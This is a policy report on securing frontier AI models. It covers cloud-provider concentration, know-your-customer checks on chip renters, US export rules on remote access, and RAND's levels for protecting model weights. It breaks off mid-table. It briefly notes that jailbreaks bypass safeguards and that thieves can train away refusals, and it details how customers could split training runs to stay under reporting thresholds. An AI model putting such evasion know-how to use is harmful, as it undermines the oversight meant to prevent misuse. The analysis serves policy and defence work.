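# How governments and AI companies coordinate the security of frontier AI, and why cloud providers are points of control

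## What has to be protected, and who controls the computers it runs on

A frontier model is an artificial-intelligence model at or near the highest general capability available at the time. A few companies build such models, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). OpenAI and Anthropic grew using data centres owned by other companies, mainly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. These are the three largest cloud providers, companies that rent out computing in their data centres. A government that wants to prevent the theft of frontier models and their misuse by paying customers therefore has to work with both the developers and the cloud providers. The cloud providers also invest in the developers, resell their models and compete with them.

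### What a frontier model consists of

Training takes compute, the processing power of thousands of specialised chips working together. The chips process an enormous body of text, images and code, adjusting a set of numbers until the model predicts that material well. Further training on human judgements shapes how the model responds to people. The finished numbers are the model weights. There can be "billions or trillions" of them, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency for competition and consumer protection.

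A model's weights are easy to copy even though they are expensive to produce. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that models at the time cost close to $1 billion to train, and that he expected this to rise to $5 to $10 billion within two years. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in under half an hour. Anyone with a copy, suitable chips and fairly ordinary software can run the model without its developer.

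A developer builds a service around the weights, with customer accounts, filters that screen requests and answers, and staff who look for abuse. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without those filters or staff. The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from training and is stored in the weights, so the thief gets it too, but can train it away.

### Theft, misuse and attacks on the infrastructure

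Theft of the weights is the hardest loss to repair, because a developer cannot take back a copied file. Preventing it depends on securing storage and hardware and limiting which employees can access the weights.

People can misuse a model through ordinary access, without breaking in. Someone opens an account, pays, and asks for help with a computer intrusion or a weapon, often using a safeguard bypass (or jailbreak), which gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, is also misuse when a rival does it at scale and without permission. It transfers some of a model's abilities without anyone taking the weights. A company has little chance of catching either kind of misuse unless it knows its customers and can examine how they use the model.

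An attack on the infrastructure targets the machines and log-in systems that AI models depend on. It may be the first step in stealing a model's weights, or it may have nothing to do with AI, since the same clouds run many other services. Ramzanali (2025) points out in *How to Regulate the Cloud* that cloud outages have grounded flights and halted government services.

A defence that works against one of these can be useless against another. Encrypting the stored weights doesn't stop a paying customer from using the model to write malware, and an intruder with an administrator's password can bypass passport checks on customers.

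### One model, from rented chips to the marketplace

A developer can rent all the hardware it uses to train its model, under an arrangement called infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which supplies raw computing power rather than finished software. The provider owns the building, the chips and the network, and runs the software that divides the machines among tenants. The developer decides what runs inside its share and which of its staff can log in. Each company keeps its own logs. The provider's records show which account holds which machines, for how long, with how much network traffic and at what price. The developer's records show what the training run was doing. From its own records, the provider can tell that a tenant has kept ten thousand chips busy for two months, but not what the resulting model will be able to do.

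After training, the weights are stored in encrypted form. The developer normally decides who may use the encryption key, but the key often sits in a key-management service that the cloud provider sells and operates. The chips need the weights in readable form while they compute, unless the hardware encrypts its own memory. The research institute RAND grades such arrangements by the attackers they can withstand, from SL1 (amateurs) to SL5 (the most capable states).

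The developer then sells access to the model through its own app and its own application programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model. The developer alone deals with these customers. It holds their accounts, prompts and answers, and it can ban a user, while the cloud provider sees only that the developer is using a lot of computing power.

Cloud marketplaces such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry let customers use many developers' models through an existing cloud account. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) describes how the cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to the developer. The provider therefore knows who the customer is and how much they use each model.

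Cloud marketplaces differ in who can read customers' conversations with a model. Under Amazon's published design for Bedrock, the model runs in accounts that Amazon controls, and the developer cannot see the logs, prompts or answers. Google also serves Claude on Vertex AI from its own machines. When Microsoft added Claude to Foundry in November 2025, Anthropic kept running the model, and Microsoft handled access and billing. A developer may therefore be able to investigate a suspicious customer itself on one marketplace but have to ask the cloud provider about the same customer on another. The detailed contracts are mostly confidential, so outsiders know only roughly who holds the keys and logs.

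Checks on outside customers also do not cover the work that takes up most of Anthropic's compute spending. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing that at least 66 percent of this spending went into training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, and at most 27 percent into serving customers.

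### How concentrated the market is

The usual market-share figures come from Synergy Research Group, a market analyst. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS had 26 percent of the world market for cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19 and Google 16, a combined 61 percent, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). A year earlier the three had 63 percent, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Over that year the market grew by 55 percent, to $167.7 billion for the quarter, and newcomers took part of the growth. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) puts Oracle at 4 percent, SpaceX (which now includes the AI developer xAI) at 3, and Anthropic and the AI specialist CoreWeave at 2 each.

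For comparison, Ramzanali reports that the top three US passenger airlines hold 63 percent of their market and the top three commercial banks hold 35 percent. Cloud market share is only an indirect measure of frontier AI, because about a third of the cloud market is AI services and the rest is ordinary business computing. Ramzanali's estimate that the three cloud companies operate roughly six in ten of the world's AI data centres is a closer indicator.

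The providers' contracts with individual developers have become very large. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and in an amended version the company commits at least $276.2 billion to the three providers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the providers deliver it.

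| Provider | Market share, Q3 2025 | Market share, Q3 2026 | Marketplace | Some of its own models | Anthropic's minimum commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | 29% | 26% | Bedrock | Nova, Titan | $110.0 billion |
| Microsoft (Azure) | 20% | 19% | Foundry | Phi | $44.9 billion |
| Google (Google Cloud) | 13% | 16% | Vertex AI | Gemini | $121.3 billion |

Larger totals have also been published, including the one in the headline of Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a MarketWatch estimate of up to $807 billion and a Reuters figure of at least $518 billion. It warns that the two are not interchangeable because they combine fixed obligations and possible spending differently, so the minimum commitments are the safer number to use.

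### Landlord, investor, reseller, competitor

Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by Hindustan Times, describes the cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". They also rent Anthropic the computers it runs on. The FTC still provides the best inside view of what these roles involve. In January 2024 it ordered five companies to hand over documents on three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. Its staff published the results a year later but blacked out many names and figures, so many of the findings concern "at least one" partnership that readers can't identify.

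The providers got much of their investment back because the developers had to spend a large part of it on the investor's own cloud, which the staff call circular spending. One provider reasoned internally that if its partner defaulted, it could rent the capacity to others or use it itself. Switching clouds was also hard for developers. Amazon's and Google's own AI chips were available only through their clouds, and software written for one kind of chip may need rewriting for another. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later.

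As investors, the providers held equity or rights to profits, along with some rights to a share of revenue. At least one also had a right to advance notice of important decisions.

At least one cloud provider that resells a developer's models had a contract that kept the developer from launching a new model on its own service before launching it on the provider's cloud. FTC staff treat this as a competition issue, but it also affects security. Such a clause would be an obstacle for a developer that wants to try out a risky model first on its own closely monitored service.

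The most uncomfortable findings concern the providers as competitors, because they mean that some of the people with legitimate access to a model's secrets work for a rival company. At least one provider had access to the outputs of its partner's model and planned to train its own models on them. In at least one partnership, employees of one company worked inside the other, and a respondent called such employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI vanished, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". The providers could also see through their marketplaces how much customers used rival models, including those of developers they had no partnership with.

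The FTC staff had documents from five companies, up to September 2024. They made no finding that anyone broke the law and did not settle the effect on competition. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented from part of the report, became chairman days after its publication. The law firm Troutman (2025) called the report's significance uncertain, given the new administration's emphasis on AI innovation and dominance.

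The partnerships have since grown larger and less exclusive. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic at the time of the report. It has now invested about $18 billion, with up to $15 billion more if conditions are met, and holds roughly 9 percent of the company, according to Hindustan Times. Cloud resale brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their agreement in October 2025. Microsoft kept about 27 percent of OpenAI, which promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, but Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing. Within a week, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. Google has begun to sell its AI chips to other data-centre operators, which has weakened that part of the lock-in.

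It is harder to establish whether rivalry already affects who gets capacity. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) relays reports, based on a leaked draft of the prospectus, that Anthropic struggles to get enough computing capacity because the providers increasingly see it as a competitor. These reports are second-hand, and every large buyer of AI chips has complained of shortages. Still, the providers could favour their own models, and Anthropic lists this as a risk.

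### Points of control

A point of control, or chokepoint, is a place that most activity must pass through and where someone can observe or stop it. Data centres look like good candidates. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins explain in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of chips in buildings that draw megawatts of power, which are easier to find, measure and restrict than data or algorithms. The concentration of computing in a few companies gives a government only a few companies to deal with, but it also means that one failure affects a great many customers. Ramzanali regards the concentration itself as a national security risk and wants Congress to separate the providers' businesses from one another.

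A few public bodies handle most of the government side of this coordination. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls, including those on advanced chips. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence and helps protect military and intelligence systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the British government. These bodies do not run the commercial data centres where frontier models are trained, so they depend on what companies show them or on what the law can compel.

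A cloud provider's usefulness as a point of control depends on what it can see, what it can refuse or shut off, how others can bypass it, and what it gains or loses by acting. A provider that only rents computers to an AI developer sees the machines and the bills, while one that also resells the developer's models can see the customers who use them. A provider might close one customer's account, withdraw a model from its marketplace or end a developer's lease, and these actions do vastly different amounts of damage. Someone who is cut off can try another provider, use a front company or buy chips outright. Cutting off a developer may hurt one of the provider's rivals, but it also puts at risk the provider's own investment, its resale fees and tens of billions of dollars in committed rent.

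Some developers fall outside this kind of control because they own their data centres. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that Meta trained its early Llama models on private clusters. One of the experts they interviewed suspected that chips smuggled into China also end up in private clusters, where they attract less attention than in a public cloud. Google is both developer and cloud provider, so no separate provider oversees its work. Anthropic is moving partly in the same direction. RTTNews reports that it already leases its own data centres, and Forlini reports that it plans to set up more.

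Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, so there is nothing left to steal, and they can't cut off users who run the models on their own hardware. But many users still need to rent chips to run a large model or train it further. The cloud provider can then ask who they are and what they want the chips for, and some policymakers and researchers want to require this.

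## Identifying and refusing customers who rent AI chips

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a bank to establish who a customer is before opening an account, keep records of how the customer uses it, and report suspicious transactions. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a KYC rule for companies that rent out AI chips. At the time, US cloud providers had no legal duty to check who was renting their advanced chips, and a company that couldn't buy such chips because of US export controls could still use them over the internet.

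The scheme would apply only to customers whose computing use exceeds a threshold, set to catch those who might be training a frontier model and leave everyone else alone. Providers would measure use in operations (single additions or multiplications), which they can work out from the chip-hours on a customer's bill. They would verify the identity of customers above the threshold, watch for fraud, keep records, and report anyone who matched a government profile of high-risk customers. The government could then order them to refuse particular customers. Egan and Heim also want official guidance on how far antitrust law lets providers share information about customers, since a customer could otherwise stay under the threshold by splitting work among several providers.

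Opponents of a blanket ban on Chinese customers argue that providers keep control over the chips they rent out. A rented chip stays in the provider's building, and the provider can see how much computing each customer uses and cut any of them off, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip or control what the buyer does with it. They also argue that a ban would cost American providers business and push China towards its own suppliers. This case slightly overstates the control that renting gives, because developers save copies of a model throughout training. A developer that loses access on day 90 of a 97-day run can still keep a mostly trained model.

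### Four jobs for a cloud provider

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that the identity check could be part of a larger role for cloud providers in AI regulation. Providers could secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing, and enforce rules by restricting access. Governments already make private companies apply rules to their own customers. For example, airlines check passengers and turn some away, and telecoms companies in some countries must keep records of what their customers do.

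A cloud provider secures the building, the hardware and the network, but it can't keep attackers out alone, because the customer controls its own software and log-ins. Heim and colleagues judge that a careful provider and a careful customer can together keep out opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not a state's hackers.

Keeping records is the easiest of the four because providers already do it to send bills, catch fraud and find broken machines. Heim and colleagues propose that providers often hold the data themselves and release it only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant, but automatically report cases such as a very large training run. After an incident, investigators could then trace the work to an account and the company behind it.

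Verifying takes more effort, because the provider has to compare what a customer has declared with what the machines are doing. Heim and colleagues think three checks are probably feasible for large customers: establishing who the customer is, telling training apart from inference (running a finished model to answer requests), and estimating how much compute the work has used. Confirming details such as which data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, would currently require reading the customer's code or data, which providers' terms of service generally rule out.

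Restricting a whole account is technically simple. The cloud provider can close it, slow it down, or hold back a large order until the customer proves that it has notified the government. Blocking a particular model is much harder because the provider doesn't normally know which model is running.

Heim and colleagues want the same duties to cover companies that train models in their own data centres, such as Google, which would then have to check on itself. Otherwise, a company could avoid the duties by calling the work internal.

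### What a provider can see without reading customer data

Heim and colleagues looked at providers' privacy policies and talked to providers to find out what information they hold and how easily a customer could falsify it.

| Information | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | Can a customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, address, payment card, internet address | Yes | Yes, much of it |
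| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| The cluster as a whole | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| The work itself | Code, training data, settings | No | Providers normally cannot inspect it |

A cloud provider can measure how much computing power a customer uses more reliably than it can establish who the customer is. It can be sure that someone used 30,000 chips for three months and still be wrong about who that was. For customers this large, Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks use, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's ultimate owners. Providers can afford this when they have only a few customers to investigate.

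A cloud provider can get a fair idea of what a customer is doing from how the machines behave. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, while little traffic goes to the outside internet. Providers told Heim and colleagues in interviews that they often already collect data on this activity to improve their service. Researchers have trained software to classify computing jobs by these signs, and in one case it distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy.

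That figure is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool them. Even 95 percent accuracy may be too low when an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Suppose a provider handles 1,000 large jobs a year and five of them are frontier training runs. Software that is wrong 5 percent of the time would wrongly flag about 50 of the other 995. Heim and colleagues therefore want customers to declare what they are doing and staff to follow up on doubtful cases.

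Some chips have a sealed-off area, called a trusted execution environment, that may eventually allow finer checks. A developer could use it to prove that it ran a certain safety test without revealing the model. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully validated this in commercial use.

### A training run as the provider sees it

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set the reporting threshold for training runs at 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from each other, so a realistic average might be 40 percent of that peak. The time needed is then

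10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 70 million chip-hours. On 30,000 chips that takes some 97 days. Heim and colleagues give a larger cluster for the same threshold, 60,000 chips for 90 days at 34 percent of peak, but with the peak used here theirs would perform nearly 1.6 × 10^26 operations. About 38,000 chips would be enough on their other assumptions.

No cloud provider could overlook such a customer. The chips alone draw about 21 megawatts, before cooling. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the bill comes to $140 million. The provider would have negotiated the contract and reserved the machines well in advance, so its sales staff would know about the customer long before any monitoring software could detect it. They would also have a strong commercial reason to avoid awkward questions, which is the main argument for requiring them to ask.

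Billing records can't show how the customer divided up the work. Thirty thousand chips over 97 days could produce one model at the threshold or ten models at a tenth of it. To tell which, the provider needs data on traffic between machines, which would show whether all 30,000 chips were working together.

### Splitting the work, and renting for inference

A customer could stay below the threshold of 10^26 operations at any one provider by training for about 32 days with each of three providers in turn, moving the partly trained model from one to the next. Each provider would count about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, a third of the threshold. Heim and colleagues propose monitoring the rate of use as well as the total. Each provider would then see the customer running 30,000 chips, fast enough to reach 10^26 operations in a little over three months, and could report the customer on that basis.

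A customer could also hide the rate by renting 3,000 chips from each of ten providers at the same time. This is harder, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and the links between data centres are slower than those inside one. Heim and colleagues' 2024 claim that large training runs needed chips in the same place was already not quite true, because Google had trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several of its own data centres. But Google controlled the network between them, while a customer of ten rival clouds would have to send large amounts of data from one provider to another. Providers measure such traffic and sometimes charge for it, so they could notice it, but they would have to compare records to establish that it all belonged to one training run. Banks face the same problem with customers who split a large payment into small ones to avoid a report.

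Renting chips for inference is harder to detect than renting them for training. The work comes in many small pieces, rises and falls with demand, and needs only a few chips to be close together. It also has no natural end, so a total such as 10^26 operations is not very informative. Reinforcement learning makes training and inference even harder to tell apart, because a model in this kind of training spends much of its time producing answers, as it does in inference.

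Someone who has stolen a model doesn't need to train it. A model with a trillion weights fits in the memory of 25 H100s, or 32 if the chips come in machines of eight, and thousands of ordinary businesses rent that many. A provider that checks only customers renting enough chips for frontier training would therefore miss the thief. To have a chance of catching them, it would have to check the identities of far more customers.

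### The 2024 proposal on foreign customers

Executive Order 14110 relied on two laws. Under the Defense Production Act, American developers had to report their own large training runs, and owners of very large clusters had to report that the clusters existed and where they were. The cluster threshold was 10^20 operations a second, the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s, so the owner of the 30,000-chip cluster in the example would not have had to report it.

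The order covered foreign customers by using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. In January 2024 the Commerce Department used this authority to propose a rule for American companies that sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS). These companies and their foreign resellers would have to run customer identification programmes, verify the identity of every foreign customer and its ultimate owners, and report foreigners who trained very large models. The government could make a provider cut off an account or a whole country, but only in response to a demonstrated pattern of malicious hacking. Heim and colleagues point out that the government would have had no explicit power to stop a foreigner from training a model that might be dangerous later.

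The proposal thus covered any foreign customer, even a student renting one chip for an afternoon, but did not cover American companies, even one training the largest model in the world. Heim and colleagues wanted checks only on frontier-scale customers, including domestic ones.

The Commerce Department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and it seems not to have issued one since. An executive order from January 2021 had also called for identity checks, because foreign hackers were renting American servers, so that part of the proposal may still have a legal basis. The rules that did take effect came from export control.

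### Chips that Chinese companies could rent but not buy

Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Export controls cover goods, software and technology that cross a border or change hands abroad. A customer who rents computing time receives none of these. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had long advised that such a service "would not be subject to" its rules. Cloud companies had based their compliance on that understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

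In October 2023 BIS extended the chip controls to exports anywhere in the world "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The extension did not expressly cover exports to data centres that would only rent computing time to such an entity. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, and new data centres there served customers in China.

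INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, was one of these customers. It got access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited in Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. The servers were 32 of Nvidia's GB200 systems, whose Blackwell chips INF Tech could not buy in China, and the deal was worth about $100 million. American politicians objected most to the Indonesian operator finding its Chinese customer before it bought the chips.

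The arrangement appeared lawful under the rules as BIS then enforced them. In November 2026 BIS said that its 2023 rule had always covered such rentals. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deals contestable (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). If BIS is right, an operator that already had a Chinese tenant when it bought the chips is in a weaker position than one that found the tenant later, because the licence duty depends on what the parties know when the chips change hands.

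### The diffusion rule and its long absence

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control overseas data centres by limiting the chips they could buy. The AI diffusion rule, published on 15 January 2025, divided the world into close allies, countries under arms embargo (including China), and everyone else. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* sets out the quotas, which were measured in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 989 × 16, or 15,800. The quota for a country was 790 million TPP, equal to about 50,000 H100s, and a country could double it by giving the US government certain assurances.

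Under the diffusion rule, data-centre operators making certain purchases had to certify that they would not transfer the chips outside a list of approved countries. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that transferring included giving access through IaaS, so the rule treated renting out a chip as a way of transferring it, at least for these buyers. If a shipment exceeded 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the chips left. Operators could also apply for approval as a "Data Center Validated End-User", which let them receive certain chips without a licence for each shipment, according to a summary on JD Supra.

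BIS never enforced the diffusion rule. The industry and several allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule and write another. The replacement appeared eighteen months later. The diffusion rule had also restricted exports of some model weights. In June 2026 the government again applied export controls to models rather than chips, in an order that took two Anthropic models offline.

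The House of Representatives tried to close this gap on 12 January 2026 by passing the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled items and punish violations, as it does for exports. The Senate had still not passed the bill by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. It lapses if it has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Some press reports treated the House vote as if it had already changed the law.

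In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used its existing powers to open a way to license some chip sales to China, with know-your-customer (KYC) checks as one of the conditions (Federal Register, 2026). The Chinese recipient has to screen its own users so that prohibited parties can't get remote access. In May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it is located. Under the same guidance, genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using the chips they already had, "until further notice".

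### The rules in force in late 2026

Further notice came in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which means that it applies at once while BIS collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. It formally repeals the diffusion rule and, for the first time, expressly requires a licence for chips that overseas data centres use to serve Chinese customers. (Its text has "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", because of a presidential order on terminology.)

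A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The same rule applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). INF Tech's 2,300 chips are faster than H100s, but even 2,300 H100s would be about three times the threshold.

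National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter must obtain and keep records of the KYC checks a data centre carries out on its customers, including whether any of them have Chinese owners behind them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the matter before it ships. After delivery, a data centre that bought its chips for other purposes needs a licence if it later rents too many of them to a Chinese company. BIS also adds up the capacity of "linked data centres" that share work, so an operator can't avoid the limit simply by splitting a customer's work among its own buildings.

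Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS decides licence applications case by case. Chips that run only commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers or social-media users see, are exempt if someone files the required notice. An operator relying on that exemption has to be confident that its customer isn't also training a language model on the chips, the same classification problem that Heim and colleagues described.

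The rule also addresses the physical diversion of chips. Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary and the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved companies. American cloud providers can therefore expand in the first five countries more easily than local competitors.

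The new duty appears not to cover data centres inside the United States, because it applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. A sale by Nvidia to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. ServerNews' *Безоблачно* cites reports from 2024 that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had rented advanced Nvidia chips from Oracle for use in the United States. The unfinished IaaS proposal would have required Oracle to verify such a customer's identity and report a large enough training run. The Remote Access Security Act could give BIS more direct power over the rental.

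The rule may also be vulnerable in court. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate remote access, but then issued the rule without them. WilmerHale thinks BIS is claiming broader authority under the existing law. It also sees a sign of disagreement within the government, because *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau's announcement, attributes the writing of the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS can argue that it is controlling what people do with exported chips, which export law has long allowed, though this argument is stronger for new shipments than for chips that have been running in Malaysia for two years.

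Nvidia has also begun to restrict its customers, reportedly refusing to sell to companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,000 of them to a Chinese company and still meet Nvidia's rule, although it would be more than five times over the government's threshold for a licence.

### Privacy, cost and customers who leave

Heim and colleagues respond to the privacy objection by arguing that their proposal concerns a few large companies, while privacy law mainly protects individuals, and that providers already collect the most useful data for billing. This response is convincing for rules that apply only above a frontier-scale threshold, but it would not have justified the 2024 proposal's checks on every foreign customer, which Heim and colleagues did not try to defend.

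Business secrets are harder to protect. Heim and colleagues concede that detailed measurements of the machines can reveal something about a customer's data. If Microsoft or Google has to monitor a rival developer's training runs for the government, it also learns how large the rival's next model will be and roughly when to expect it. Strict internal rules on who sees the measurements would help, but the developer would have to trust its competitor to follow them. The November rule creates a similar problem further up the supply chain, because chip suppliers now have to ask data centres about their customers.

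The cost of checking depends mostly on the threshold. An identity check adds a negligible amount to the cost of a $140 million contract. A customer renting 750 H100s, at the same assumed $2 an hour per chip, pays a little over $1 million a month. Many more companies spend that much, and a foreign data centre operator has to trace the ownership of each one to be sure it has no Chinese parent. The operator may lose more by turning away customers whose ownership is unclear than it spends on the checks.

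When Egan and Heim wrote, the most serious objection was that a duty binding only American providers would drive customers to foreign clouds. The providers would lose business, and the government could no longer monitor those customers. Egan and Heim hoped for international agreement, and Heim and colleagues called it essential to the scheme's success. The November rule relies instead on foreign clouds' need for American chips. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls, and Malaysia has said that its data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. This approach works only as long as the alternatives to American chips are worse. Telepolis describes Huawei's and Cambricon's chips as slower and more power-hungry than Nvidia's, but every customer the rule drives away gives those companies more money to catch up.

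Fixed thresholds become too loose or too strict as technology improves. Better training methods produce the same abilities with fewer operations, so a limit of 10^26 operations gradually lets more dangerous models through. A limit on computing capacity becomes stricter as chips improve, because 12 million TPP is 750 H100s but only 375 chips that are twice as fast. In time, it will cover quite ordinary customers. Heim and colleagues recommend constantly revising the thresholds and adding other criteria, such as the type of training data. An agency that can change its own rule can make such revisions, but criteria based on training data would again run into the problem that providers can't see it.

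The November threshold is low enough to prevent customers who stay below it from training at large scale. A customer with 750 H100s in one place would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The threshold is less effective against inference, because the same chips could run 23 copies of a trillion-weight model. A Chinese company could also rent the same number of chips again from another operator whose data centres are not linked to the first operator's.

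## Protecting model weights in data centres the developer does not own

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights can run the model on a few dozen rented chips, too few to stand out among a cloud provider's ordinary customers. Defenders have a better chance of stopping the theft earlier, where the weights are stored and used. OpenAI and Anthropic store and run their models largely in data centres that other companies own, so the weights can be stolen through those companies' staff or software even if the developers manage their own well.

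### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for measuring this protection comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, listed about 38 ways to obtain a model's weights, and asked experts which classes of attacker could use each one. Each security level on the scale is the protection needed to stop one class of attacker, and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

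| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multi-factor log-in, access logs, a cloud provider's ordinary data centre |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Weights kept only on servers, keys in a key-management system, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access for fewer people, interfaces that make copying difficult, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
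| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Encryption during use, hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much effort a state puts into the attack. SL4 is meant to withstand operations that a leading agency can carry out more than 100 times a year, and SL5 is meant to withstand the handful it cares about most.

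Security is layered because any one layer may fail. If each layer fails one time in ten and the failures are unrelated, two layers both fail one time in 100, and four all fail one time in 10,000. In a rented data centre, the failures may well be related. If the same cloud administrator can switch off all four layers, the protection they give is closer to that of one layer than of four independent ones.

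Nevo and colleagues offer the levels as a rough guide, not a certification standard. The experts they consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that developing the missing measures might take five years.

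### Dividing the work between developer and cloud provider

The security levels apply to a whole system, which in a rented data centre is divided between the developer and the cloud provider. Renting helps at the lower levels, because a large cloud provider already has guards, modern log-in systems and experienced security staff. From SL3 upwards, renting complicates security because the attacker may be an employee, and the developer can't vet, monitor or dismiss the cloud provider's employees.

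The following division reflects who normally owns or operates each part, though a contract can change it.

| Measure | Developer | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
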